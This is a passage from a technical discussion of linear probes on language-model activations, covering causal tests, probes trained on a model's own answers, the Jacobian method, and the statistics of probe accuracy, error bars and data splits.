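Erasure shows how altering a layer changes the output, but not the computation in between. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (August 2026) examined the model's internal computation. They used a transcoder, a network that approximates part of each layer's computation with a small number of active features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Researchers normally use such features to trace why a model favours a particular next token, but Palit and colleagues used them to trace the scores of linear probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truth. They took the truth statements from Marks and Tegmark.

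For each text, they made two maps, one of the features that contributed to the probe's score and one of those that contributed to the next token. They then switched off either the features that appeared in only one map or those that appeared in both. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters).

| Features switched off | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truth score | Next token changed |
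|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's map | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's map | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both maps | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that a model encodes a concept and produces its output through separate mechanisms. Their evidence is good for toxicity but much weaker for truth, as they partly acknowledge. In Gemma, switching off the shared features removed 93% of the truth score and changed the next token in two thirds of cases, so most of what the truth probe detects also matters for the output. In Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), switching off the features specific to the truth probe had almost no effect on its score.

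The features can provide evidence of confounds. Two first-layer features that respond to insults and swear words explain much of the toxicity score. The most informative feature for sentiment was almost equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to recognise the kind of text rather than the opinion. Among the most informative features for truth, one responds to place names and another to names in academic settings. A place-name feature alone cannot distinguish "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Italy", so the probe must combine it with other information. But it ties the probe to statements about geography, which may help explain why truth probes often fail on other subjects. The method is incomplete, because the transcoder can merge several features or miss some altogether.

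The result of a causal test also depends on which output is measured. Palit and colleagues looked at the token that follows a text, which for a statement about a city may have little to do with whether the statement is true. Marks and Tegmark asked the model to judge whether a statement was true, and the truth direction had a strong effect on its answer. A direction that has no influence while a model reads a sentence may still be essential when it answers a question about that sentence, so a causal test for the four sentence tasks should measure the model's answer to the question that the label answers.

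## Predicting the model's own answer instead of the correct label

Researchers can also train a probe to predict the model's answer instead of the correct label. Suppose a model calls the sentence "The capital city of Laos is Vienna" true. A probe for the model's answer should then output "true", even though the correct label is "false". The two targets differ only where the model or the dataset is wrong, so a probe trained on one will also score well on the other for sentences the model gets right. A probe can predict the model's mistakes on new sentences only if those mistakes follow a pattern that the probe can detect in the activations.

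### Wrong answers that a probe can read

Arithmetic is a clean example because nobody disputes the correct label. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) sums such as 327 + 471 and probed the activation just before the answer. They chose 800 sums so that the model got the first digit right in about half of them. In the last few layers, logistic regression predicted the first digit of the model's answer with about 92% accuracy. A probe trained to predict the correct digit also scored above 90%. The two digits differ in about half of the sums, so a probe that could only read the model's digit would get the correct one about half of the time.

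The second result could mean that the probe had learned to add. Sun and colleagues doubt this because the numbers to be added were already readable at layer 5, while the sum became readable only in much later layers. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since 560 training sums may be too few for a probe to learn addition from any layer. Either way, comparing the two predicted digits is useful because the model has probably made a mistake when they differ. This check was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

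Using the model's answer as the target also means that nobody has to label anything. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, had Llama 3.1 8B write an explanation before each answer on 27 text classification datasets. A linear probe predicted the answer from the last token of the prompt. Accepting the probe's prediction when it was confident, and letting the model continue otherwise, saved 65% of the computation on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. But their probes could not predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong. A model that lacks a fact may have nothing in its activations to show that its answer is wrong, whereas Gemma had probably worked out part of the sum.

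A linear probe can also miss an answer that a more flexible probe finds. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on a multiple-choice test. The best linear probe was only 32% accurate, while an attention probe, which learns how to combine activations from different positions, reached 88%. The attention probe scored 28% with random labels, so it had not simply learned the task.

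### Linear relational probing

Valer and colleagues wanted to know whether a linear probe can predict a model's answers about language, tense, subjectivity and truth from the sentence alone. The idea comes from Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, who studied when one activation is a linear function of another. Let h be the final activation for a sentence, and h_q the final activation for the same sentence followed by a question. The question has a linear representation if there are a fixed matrix L and a fixed vector d such that

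h_q = L h + d

for every possible text. The equation may hold for only part of the activation, that is, within a subspace. Marconato and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, linear properties of this kind hold either in all models that assign the same next-token probabilities or in none of them. This matters because two models can behave identically and still have different numbers inside. A property that depended on the choice of numbers would reveal little about what the models had learned.

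The model scores each possible answer y by multiplying its final activation by a vector g_y that belongs to that answer. Substituting the equation above gives

g_y · h_q = (Lᵀg_y) · h + g_y · d

This is a linear probe on the sentence alone, with weights Lᵀg_y and constant g_y · d. Linear relational probing requires only that such a probe exists for a short list of answers. At a given layer, there must be weights w_y and constants b_y such that

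p(y | sentence and question) = exp(w_y · h + b_y) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

for every answer on the list and every text. Here h is the sentence's activation at that layer, and the model's probabilities are rescaled to sum to one over the list. This is a much weaker requirement than a full map between activations. With three tenses, only the differences between the three scores matter, so the probe has to find just two directions among Llama's 4,096 dimensions.

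The weaker form of the definition requires only that the probe and the model have the same top answer. If the model gives "past" a probability of 0.98 for a sentence and the probe gives it 0.60, they satisfy the weaker form for that sentence but not the full one. The full definition covers every string of characters, including nonsense, so no experiment can establish that it holds. Valer and colleagues therefore measure how closely it holds on ordinary sentences.

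### Training the probe on the tense question

Take the sentence "Yesterday, we watched a movie." To make one training example, a researcher runs the model twice:

1. The first run contains only the sentence. The researcher keeps the activation at the last position in the chosen layer.
2. The second run contains the instructions, the sentence and the cue for the answer. Suppose the model gives "past" a probability of 0.72, "present" 0.064 and "future" 0.016, and spreads the rest over other words. Dividing by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

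The three rescaled probabilities are the training target. The researchers use the dataset's label, "past", only for scoring after training.

The probe's loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In its standard form, averaged over N sentences, it is

D = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_y p_i(y) log(p_i(y) / q_i(y))

where p_i(y) is the model's probability for answer y on sentence i and q_i(y) is the probe's. It is zero if the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. Valer and colleagues print the fraction upside down, which would make the result negative, and minimising it would drive the probe away from the model. The values they report are positive, so this is presumably a misprint.

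For the film sentence, a probe that gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 has a divergence of 0.04, while one that gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 has a divergence of 0.38. Both give "past" the highest probability, so they get the same score if only the top answer counts.

This training is very close to ordinary logistic regression. If the model gives one answer a probability of 1, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the probe's probability for that answer, which is the usual logistic regression loss with the model's answer in place of the correct label. If the model spreads its probability over several answers, the probe is trained to match the probability the model gives each one.

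### What the probe recovered

Valer and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B with 8-bit weights on 8,090 to 10,000 sentences per label, split 80/20 for training and testing. The main results come from the middle layer (layer 16 in Llama and layer 13 in Gemma).

The baseline is the same probe trained on shuffled data, in which each activation is paired with the model's answer to another sentence chosen at random. Shuffling keeps the overall frequency of each answer but breaks any link between answer and activation. The table gives F1 scores for Llama.

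| Label | Model's answer against correct label | Probe against correct label | Probe against model's answer | Shuffled probe against model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Tense | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Subjectivity | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Truth | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

The probe matches Llama's answers far more often than the shuffled baseline does. For tense, subjectivity and truth, it also matches Llama's answers more often than it matches the correct labels, and it scores the same as Llama against the correct labels. This suggests that the probe reproduces many of Llama's mistakes.

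The truth results allow a rough estimate of how many mistakes Llama and the probe share. True and false sentences are equally common, so F1 should be close to accuracy. If all the scores describe the same sentences, then out of every 100, Llama gets 14 wrong, the probe gets 14 wrong, and they disagree on 6. There are only two possible answers, so whenever they disagree, either Llama or the probe is wrong, but not both. Since they make equally many mistakes, each is wrong in 3 of the 6 disagreements, and they share their other 11 mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share about 2.

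The same calculation for subjectivity gives about 31 shared mistakes out of 37, though F1 is a poorer guide to accuracy for this task because its labels are unevenly split. Many of these may not be mistakes in the ordinary sense, because the prompt's "fact or opinion" does not match the annotators' rules. Llama may be consistently applying the everyday distinction between fact and opinion, and if so, a probe could learn it.

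Valer and colleagues do not report how well a probe trained on the correct labels does on the same activations. If such a probe scored well above 0.63 on subjectivity, Llama's activations would contain information about the annotators' categories that its answers do not reflect. Their results cannot show whether this is the case.

They also have no baseline that uses only the text. The shuffled probe shows that the answers cannot be guessed from their frequencies, but surface cues might predict them well, including the mistakes. If Llama called every sentence containing "should" an opinion, a word count would predict those answers without using any activations. A text classifier trained on Llama's answers with the same split would show how much the activations add.

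#### Matching the top answer or the probabilities

Valer and colleagues also trained a linear support vector machine on Llama's top answers, which tests the weaker form of the definition. This probe agreed with Llama almost as often as the probe trained on probabilities, with F1 scores of 0.98, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.93 in the order of the table. But its divergence from Llama's probabilities was much larger, for example 0.76 against 0.02 for tense, partly because support vector machines are not designed to produce probabilities. The result also shows that a high F1 is weak evidence that a probe meets the full definition.

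Gemma illustrates this better because its answers are more extreme. Its probe matched the model's answers on tense (0.95) and truth (0.90) about as well as Llama's did, but the divergences were 0.23 and 0.42, compared with 0.02 and 0.04 for Llama. For language, the F1 was 0.62 and the divergence was 2.19. Gemma is very confident in most of its answers, so the divergence is large whenever the probe puts probability on other answers. Valer and colleagues conclude that Gemma satisfies the weaker form for language and tense in its early and middle layers, but not clearly the full form.

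With such large differences between two small models, it would be rash to assume that a larger or newer one behaves like Llama.

### When the answers hardly vary

A probe can match a model perfectly without reading anything. If the model gives the same probabilities for every sentence, a probe can set all its weights to zero and reproduce them with its constants. Valer and colleagues check for this with a collapse score based on entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. They scale entropy so that it is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when all answers are equally likely. The score is

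C = 1 − (entropy of the average probabilities) + (average entropy of the individual probabilities)

Imagine four sentences and two possible answers, "fact" and "opinion":

- **The same answer every time.** The model gives "fact" 0.95 for all four sentences. The average is also 0.95, so both entropies are 0.29 and cancel out. The collapse score is 1.
- **Two answers each way.** The model gives "fact" 0.95 for two sentences and 0.05 for the other two. Each sentence still has an entropy of 0.29, but the average is 0.50, which has an entropy of 1. The collapse score is 1 − 1 + 0.29 = 0.29.

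A model that always assigns each answer a probability of 0.50 also has a collapse score of 1. The score therefore measures how little the probabilities change between sentences, whether or not the model is confident.

It also provides a baseline that Valer and colleagues do not use. Among probes that ignore the sentence, the best one always gives the model's average probabilities. Its divergence is

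D₀ = (1 − C) × ln k

where k is the number of possible answers and ln is the natural logarithm. The next table gives this value for each task, calculated from the published collapse scores, next to the published divergences.

| Model and label | Collapse score | Best constant guess | Shuffled probe | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, language | 0.46 | 1.62 | 2.04 | 0.06 |
| Llama, tense | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
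| Llama, subjectivity | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Llama, truth | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Gemma, language | 0.22 | 2.34 | 6.16 | 2.19 |
| Gemma, tense | 0.05 | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.23 |
| Gemma, subjectivity | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Gemma, truth | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.42 |

The constant guess is harder to beat than the shuffled probe, which fits chance patterns in its training data and then makes confident errors on new sentences. Llama's probe easily beats both on all four labels. Gemma's probe clearly beats the constant guess only on tense. It scores much better than the shuffled probe on language (2.19 against 6.16), but barely better than the constant guess. The constant guesses are approximate, because the collapse scores may not come from exactly the test sentences.

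Gemma's collapse score on subjectivity is 0.91, meaning that its probabilities are almost the same whatever the sentence. This leaves very little for a probe to predict, and the trained probe did worse than the constant guess. The F1 of 0.50, which Valer and colleagues read as "no degree of linearity", is hard to interpret for the same reason. If Gemma nearly always gives one answer, a probe that always predicts that answer has an F1 close to 1 for it and 0 for the other, which gives a macro-F1 of about 0.50. So the probe may agree with Gemma on almost every sentence. The result is evidence neither for nor against a linear representation of subjectivity, and mainly shows that this prompt did not get varied answers from Gemma.

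### The Jacobian method

The main alternative to a trained probe is the linear relational embedding (LRE). Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, developed it for facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". Let s be the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in some middle layer, and F(s) the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". The function F is complicated, but close to a known example s₀ it is approximately linear:

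F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in each entry of s affects each entry of F(s). The method calculates J directly from the model for a few examples and averages the results, so there is no classifier to train.

In practice, this estimate changes too little from one subject to the next. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain the problem by writing the averaged approximation as

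F(s) ≈ average over i of [F(s_i) + β J_i(s − s_i)]

The first term is the same for every subject. With β = 1, this term dominates, and the method predicts much the same answer for every subject. A larger β gives more weight to the part that depends on the subject.

Hernandez and colleagues scored a linear map by how often its top answer matched the model's. They used only facts that the model got right, so the model's answer was also the correct label. In GPT-J, an older model, the answers matched more than 60% of the time for almost half of the 47 relations. For the chief executives of companies, the answers matched at most 6% of the time, although GPT-J named 69 of the executives correctly. GPT-J must compute those names in a way that a linear map cannot approximate.

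They also used the maps on prompts designed to make the model repeat a falsehood. One prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then begins the sentence a third time. GPT-J gave the correct answer in only 2% of these cases. Applying the map to the activation at "England" gave it in 54%. A method fitted to the model's normal answers can therefore recover a fact that the model encodes but does not output.

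High agreement is easier to reach when there are few possible answers. Rohweder and colleagues found that the method matched OLMo 3 7B on 87.5% of capital cities but 7.5% of people's fathers. It did better than they expected on the gender of names, which has only two answers, and on universities. For universities, the score counts only the first token, which was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map can also match the model without being specific to the question. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied each relation's map to the other relations' subjects and concluded that the maps extract coarse properties that many relations share.

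#### Comparing the two methods on sentences

Valer and colleagues adapted the Jacobian method to whole sentences, using five examples for each map. The table compares it with their trained probe on Gemma.

| Label | F1 against model's answer, LRE | F1 against model's answer, probe | Divergence, LRE | Divergence, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 2.19 |
| Tense | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
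| Subjectivity | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Truth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

The Jacobian method came close to the probe only on truth, where it did slightly better on Gemma and slightly worse on Llama. Valer and colleagues conclude that the method misses linear structure that their probe finds. Their conclusion is convincing for tense, because a linear map from the activation to the answers clearly exists and the method did not find it.

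However, the comparison between the methods is uneven. The Jacobian method needs a different prompt template, so the two methods were predicting different sets of answers. This matters most for the language task. With the Jacobian method's template, the results on Gemma were strongly biased towards "Arabic" and "Swahili", and the F1 against the correct labels was 0.01. The low divergence of 0.45 is therefore not evidence that the method works well, because answers that vary so little are easy to match.

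The Jacobian method may also have been poorly tuned. Valer and colleagues tried values of β up to 5, and 5 worked best for three of Llama's four labels and one of Gemma's, so a larger value might have worked better. The probe also learned from the model's answers to thousands of sentences, while each Jacobian map came from five sentences.

A good Jacobian map also shows that the model's own computation from the activation to the answer is close to linear, whereas a trained probe shows only that some linear function predicts the outcome, however the model arrives at it. Hernandez and colleagues could run their maps backwards to calculate how to change the activation for "Miles Davis" so that the model would answer "guitar". Relations with more faithful maps were generally easier to edit. Valer and colleagues did not change any activations and left such tests to future work.

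The trained probe is much faster. It took about 40 minutes per label to cover every layer, while the Jacobian method took about 30 minutes for a single layer, or about 16 hours for all 32 layers of Llama.

### Differences between layers

Because the probe takes little compute, Valer and colleagues could repeat the experiment at every layer, changing only the activation and keeping the model's final answer as the target. In Llama, the probe predicted answers about language and tense well from the early layers. For subjectivity and truth, its F1 rose gradually and peaked in the middle layers. Gemma showed a similar pattern, except for subjectivity.

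Valer and colleagues interpret this as a progression from surface features to abstract ones, which earlier studies had also found. That is plausible, but a probe that detects characters or the word "will" would also succeed early on language and tense, because neither cue requires later layers. The rise for truth is more informative, at least for statements whose wording gives no clue to the answer, because the model has to combine the subject with something it has learned.

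In the last layers, the divergence often increased again, slightly in Llama and more clearly in Gemma. This may be because late layers discard information about the current word and keep what is needed to predict the next one, as Hernandez and colleagues suggest. Their maps for the sport that an athlete plays worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. When they removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the answer came directly after the name, the maps kept working in the late layers. After a complete sentence, the next word usually starts another sentence, and the tense or truth of the previous one may do little to help predict it.

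### Asking the question in other words

A model's answer, unlike the correct label, depends on how the question is worded. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, collected 319 new instructions from researchers for tasks in two standard benchmarks. Five instruction-tuned models lost between 2.2 and 5.6 points of accuracy on average when these instructions replaced the kind used in training. One model even did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new one for the right task. These models are old by now, but any probe that predicts a model's own answer still has a target specific to one wording of the question.

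Valer and colleagues therefore asked the question about language in four languages and the question about truth with three pairs of answers. The table gives the F1 between the middle-layer probe's predictions and the model's answers.

| Question | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Language, asked in English | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Language, asked in Italian | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Language, asked in Spanish | 0.95 | 0.51 |
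| Language, asked in Chinese | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Truth, "True" or "False" | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truth, "Valid" or "Invalid" | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Truth, "Yes" or "No" | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The choice of answer words made almost no difference at this layer, although it did make a difference in Gemma's early layers. The language of the question mattered more, especially for Gemma.

Each row reports a separate probe, trained and tested on the model's answers to one wording. The table shows that the answers are about equally predictable for every wording. It does not show that the model gives the same answers each time, or that the probes use the same direction. Applying the "True or False" probe to the "Yes or No" answers would test both. A high score would mean that the probe detects a judgement largely independent of the wording.

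### The place of the question

The definition of linear relational probing puts the question after the sentence. Valer and colleagues put the instructions before the sentence and only a short cue, such as "Truthfulness:", after it, because this order makes the models more likely to give one of the permitted answers. They acknowledge that their results might not hold for the original order.

The order matters because the models process text from left to right. If the question comes last, it cannot affect the activations for the sentence, so the probe reads one of the activations that the model uses to compute its answer. If the instructions come first, they can change how the model processes the sentence. The probe's activation then comes from a separate run and plays no part in producing the answer. In that case, a high score means that activations from reading the sentence alone predict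 the model's answer, which is weaker evidence about how the model gets from the sentence to the answer.

For truth, the two kinds of run differ inside the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Poulis and colleagues found that adding a question before the statement and "Answer:" after it rotated the truth direction for simple facts by almost 90 degrees. A probe may therefore predict Llama's answers from the plain sentence without using the direction that represents the judgement when Llama answers. Poulis and colleagues did not test the other three labels.

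## How many labelled sentences are enough

Valer and colleagues had between 8,090 and 10,000 sentences for each label, while other researchers have trained probes on fewer than a hundred. A researcher needs enough training sentences for the probe to learn a pattern instead of memorising examples, enough test sentences to measure the score precisely, and enough kinds of sentence for the score to hold beyond the dataset. A dataset can easily meet one of these needs but not another.

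### Why a perfect training score shows nothing

A linear probe with thousands of weights can fit labels that have nothing to do with the sentences. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how easily this happens. There are 2^p ways to give p points one of two labels each, and he counted how many of these labellings a flat boundary separates without a mistake.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. If a boundary that separates the old points can pass exactly through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so both labels work for it. Otherwise only one label works. Let N be the number of adjustable numbers in the boundary, including the constant. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one of them, so the number of separable labellings C follows the rule

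C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

and the solution is

C(p, N) = 2 Σ_{i=0}^{N−1} (p − 1 choose i)

For example, a straight line dividing four points in a plane has N = 3, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings where diagonally opposite corners share a label and the two diagonal pairs have different labels.

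If the points are in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on a line, the share of labellings that are separable, C/2^p, equals the chance of getting at most N − 1 heads in p − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This share is close to 1 when there are few points, exactly one half when p = 2N, and close to 0 soon after that.

Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers, so N is 4,097 and the halfway point is 8,194 sentences. All four of Valer and colleagues' training sets are smaller, with 6,472 to 8,000 sentences. With 8,000 sentences, a linear probe on Llama can perfectly fit 98.5% of all possible two-way labellings, and with the smaller sets it can fit practically all of them.

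Random labels are easier to fit when there are more than two, as with tense, which has three, and language, which has twenty. A probe can separate each label from all the others, and these uneven splits are easier to separate than even ones. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, calculated that the limit for random labels is about 3.9 points per dimension when 90% of the points share a label, instead of 2 for an even split. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so its limit is about 4,600 sentences for an even split and about 9,000 for a 90/10 split. Each language makes up only about 5% of the sentences, so even Gemma's 7,634 training sentences would be separable if the languages were assigned at random.

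Candès and Sur also show that separation becomes easier when the labels depend on the points. A researcher should therefore expect perfect training accuracy whether or not the activations contain the property. The same is true of much larger networks. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses a 2017 experiment in which image classifiers fitted random labels almost perfectly. Their training error was low on both real and random labels, and only their test error differed between the two.

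Valer and colleagues' own probe has a harder task because it must match the model's probabilities, not just its top answer. With two possible answers, a probe on Llama can match arbitrary probabilities exactly for at most 4,097 sentences, half of Cover's number. The probe can therefore still fit many chance patterns.

### Regularisation

Logistic regression also has no best solution when the training data are separable. Suppose a two-label probe gets every training sentence right, and one sentence scores 2 in favour of its correct label, which gives a penalty of 0.127. Doubling all the weights and the constant raises the score to 4 and reduces the penalty to 0.018. Doubling them again reduces it to 0.0003. The penalty keeps falling as the weights grow, so the final weights depend on when the software stops.

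Regularisation solves this by penalising large weights. The usual form, called L2 or ridge, adds (λ/2)(w · w) to the average penalty. A larger λ makes the probe rely more on patterns that many sentences share and less on quirks of individual sentences. Researchers choose λ by trying several values on a separate validation set.

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this choice matters on six instruction-tuned models and six datasets, comparing a probe with a tuned λ to one with a fixed λ and to a difference-of-means probe. The table gives test accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on four of the datasets, at the layer that did best on the validation sentences.

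| Dataset | Difference of means | Fixed λ | Tuned λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 97.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Counterfact | 81.2% | 85.5% | 88.6% |
| Common claims | 70.2% | 67.4% | 73.5% |
| Hate speech | 70.7% | 69.8% | 77.0% |

Tuning made no useful difference for the city statements, which are easy, but added seven points for hate speech. The average gain across all models and datasets was 3.1 points.

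Tuning also made the probe's direction more stable. Gao and colleagues refitted the probes 20 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the training data. The typical cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without. The difference of means was even more stable, but 4.0 points less accurate than the tuned probe. For a researcher who wants to erase or add a direction, stability may matter more than that difference in accuracy.

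### How precise a score is

A test score is an estimate from a sample of sentences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting its standard error, which for accuracy is

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the score and n is the number of test sentences. The 95% interval is s ± 1.96 × SE. If a researcher drew many test sets and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the probe's accuracy on all sentences of that kind.

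Valer and colleagues' smallest test set, for subjectivity, has 1,618 sentences. A score of 0.63 on it has a margin of ±0.024, and a score of 0.95 has a margin of ±0.011. With 250 test sentences, the margins would be ±0.060 and ±0.027. These margins are only approximate for F1, which is not a simple average over sentences. A better method is the bootstrap, which recalculates F1 on thousands of random resamples of the test sentences.

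For a difference between two scores, the margin is 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²). The table applies this to some of Valer and colleagues' results, treating F1 as accuracy. Their other test sets have 1,825 to 2,000 sentences, so the actual margins for language, tense and truth are slightly smaller than those shown, which are calculated for 1,618 sentences.

| Comparison | F1 scores | Margin, 1,618 sentences | Margin, 250 sentences |
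|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, subjectivity: probe against the model's answer or the correct label | 0.88 and 0.63 | 0.028 | 0.072 |
| Llama, language: question in English or Italian | 0.98 and 0.90 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Llama, subjectivity: probe trained on probabilities or support vector machine | 0.88 and 0.85 | 0.024 | 0.060 |
| Gemma, truth: Jacobian method or probe | 0.92 and 0.90 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
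| Tense: Gemma's or Llama's answers against the correct label | 0.90 and 0.89 | 0.021 | 0.054 |

Even 250 sentences would be enough to detect the differences of 0.25 and 0.08, but detecting the advantage over the support vector machine requires the larger test set. The Jacobian method's lead on truth is about as large as its margin of error, and because both scores are rounded, the difference before rounding could be anything from 0.01 to 0.03. The tense scores do not show which model is better. Valer and colleagues write that Llama does better on all four labels, although Gemma's tense score is higher. Llama's 0.63 on subjectivity is too close to the majority-class baseline of 0.64 to count as worse.

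These margins are wider than necessary when both scores come from the same sentences. Two probes usually find the same sentences hard, so Miller recommends taking the difference sentence by sentence. If exactly one of the two is right on a share d of the sentences, and their accuracies differ by δ, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √((d − δ²)/n)

If d is 5% for the probe and the support vector machine, the margin on 1,618 sentences falls from 0.024 to 0.011. On 250 sentences it falls from 0.060 to 0.027, which would be just small enough to support a difference of 0.03. Readers can do this calculation only if researchers publish the results for each sentence.

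The same formulas help with planning. For two accuracies near 0.90 that differ by 0.01, the margin shrinks to the size of the difference at about 6,900 test sentences, or about 1,900 if the comparison is paired and d is 5%. Because d is rarely known in advance, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, use a small pilot study to estimate how many more examples would distinguish two probing set-ups.

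The formula is unreliable on very small test sets. If a probe gets all 20 test sentences right, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, yet a probe with a true accuracy of 86% would also get all 20 right about one time in twenty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the formula with fewer than a few hundred test items. When one label is rare, its recall also depends on only a few sentences, even in a large test set.

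All of these intervals treat the probe as fixed, so they do not include the variation from training it on a different random split. Gao and colleagues repeated everything on five splits for this reason. Many researchers who evaluate language models still report no uncertainty at all, which is why *evalci* (2026), a software package for calculating such intervals, exists.

### Near-duplicate sentences

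The formula also assumes that the test sentences are independent, and templates break this assumption. A probe that mislabels one statement about Baghdad may well mislabel the others, so the fourth statement about a city adds less information than the first. For n sentences in groups of m, a standard approximation for the effective number of sentences is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the probe's results on two sentences in the same group. Suppose a test set has 1,000 statements about 250 cities, with four for each city. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth 400 independent statements. If the probe always gets all four right or all four wrong, they are worth only 250.

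Miller gives a formula that needs no estimate of ρ and works for groups of any size:

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i is the score on sentence i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different sentences in the same group. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the groups tripled the standard error, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On a mathematics test that repeats 250 problems in ten languages, it nearly doubled the standard error.

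The problem is worse when many activations come from a single sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) collected 50 activations for each of 80 training sentences by having the model repeat the sentence, which gave 4,000 training activations from only 80 different sentences. Its sentiment probe for Llama 3.1 8B was 88.7% accurate on 20 more sentences. If each test sentence also supplied 50 activations, the simple formula gives a margin of ±2 points for the 1,000 activations. But if all activations from a sentence are right or wrong together, the margin is about ±14 points.

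Near-duplicates can also inflate the score if a random split puts "I will go to the concert" in the training set and "I will go to the party" in the test set. Keeping related sentences in the same set avoids this, as it does with verb forms and news articles. *Neurofeedback* held out all 50 activations of a sentence together when choosing λ.

### Scores below chance

A probe that finds nothing should be right about half the time on two balanced labels, as it would be if it always gave the same answer. Some probes do much worse, which can happen because of how the researcher split the data.

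Training a probe on all but one sentence and testing it on the one held out, for each sentence in turn, can give 0% accuracy when the activations contain no information about truth. With 50 true and 50 false sentences, holding out a true one leaves 49 true and 50 false for training. A probe that has learned only which label is more common then predicts "false", which is wrong. Holding out a false sentence leaves more true sentences than false ones, so the probe predicts "true" and is wrong again.

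Paired statements produce the same effect on a larger scale. Marks and Tegmark's cities dataset has one true and one false statement for each city. After a random 80/20 split, about 80% of the test statements have their partner in the training set, always with the opposite label. A probe that had only memorised a label for each city would get all of these wrong and guess half of the rest correctly, for an accuracy of about 10%.

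A researcher saw a milder form of this after shuffling the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, which destroys what the model has learned. The probes were trained on 80% of the city and negated city statements, and some scored below 50% on the rest. They had 5,120 dimensions and about 2,400 training statements, so they could memorise every training statement. Each city has four statements, two true and two false. If a true one is in the test set, two of the other three are false, so anything the probe has memorised about the city favours the wrong label.

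One suggested remedy was to draw the training and test statements independently, with replacement. This removes the bias, but the same statement can appear in both sets. With 500 training draws from 1,496 statements, each test statement has a 28% chance of also being in the training set. Keeping all statements about a city on the same side of the split works better. A weaker version of the bias can remain for countries, because each country also appears in roughly equal numbers of true and false statements.

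Reversing the answers of a probe that scores below chance does not fix it. *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability*, a small-sample study in a very different field, shows why. Its classifiers sometimes scored well above chance on training data but below chance on test data, so nothing before the test indicated that the answers needed reversing.

A probe can also score low on a different dataset because of what it learned. Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" probe failed on "smaller than" statements for this reason, not because of how they split the data.

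### Enough kinds of sentence

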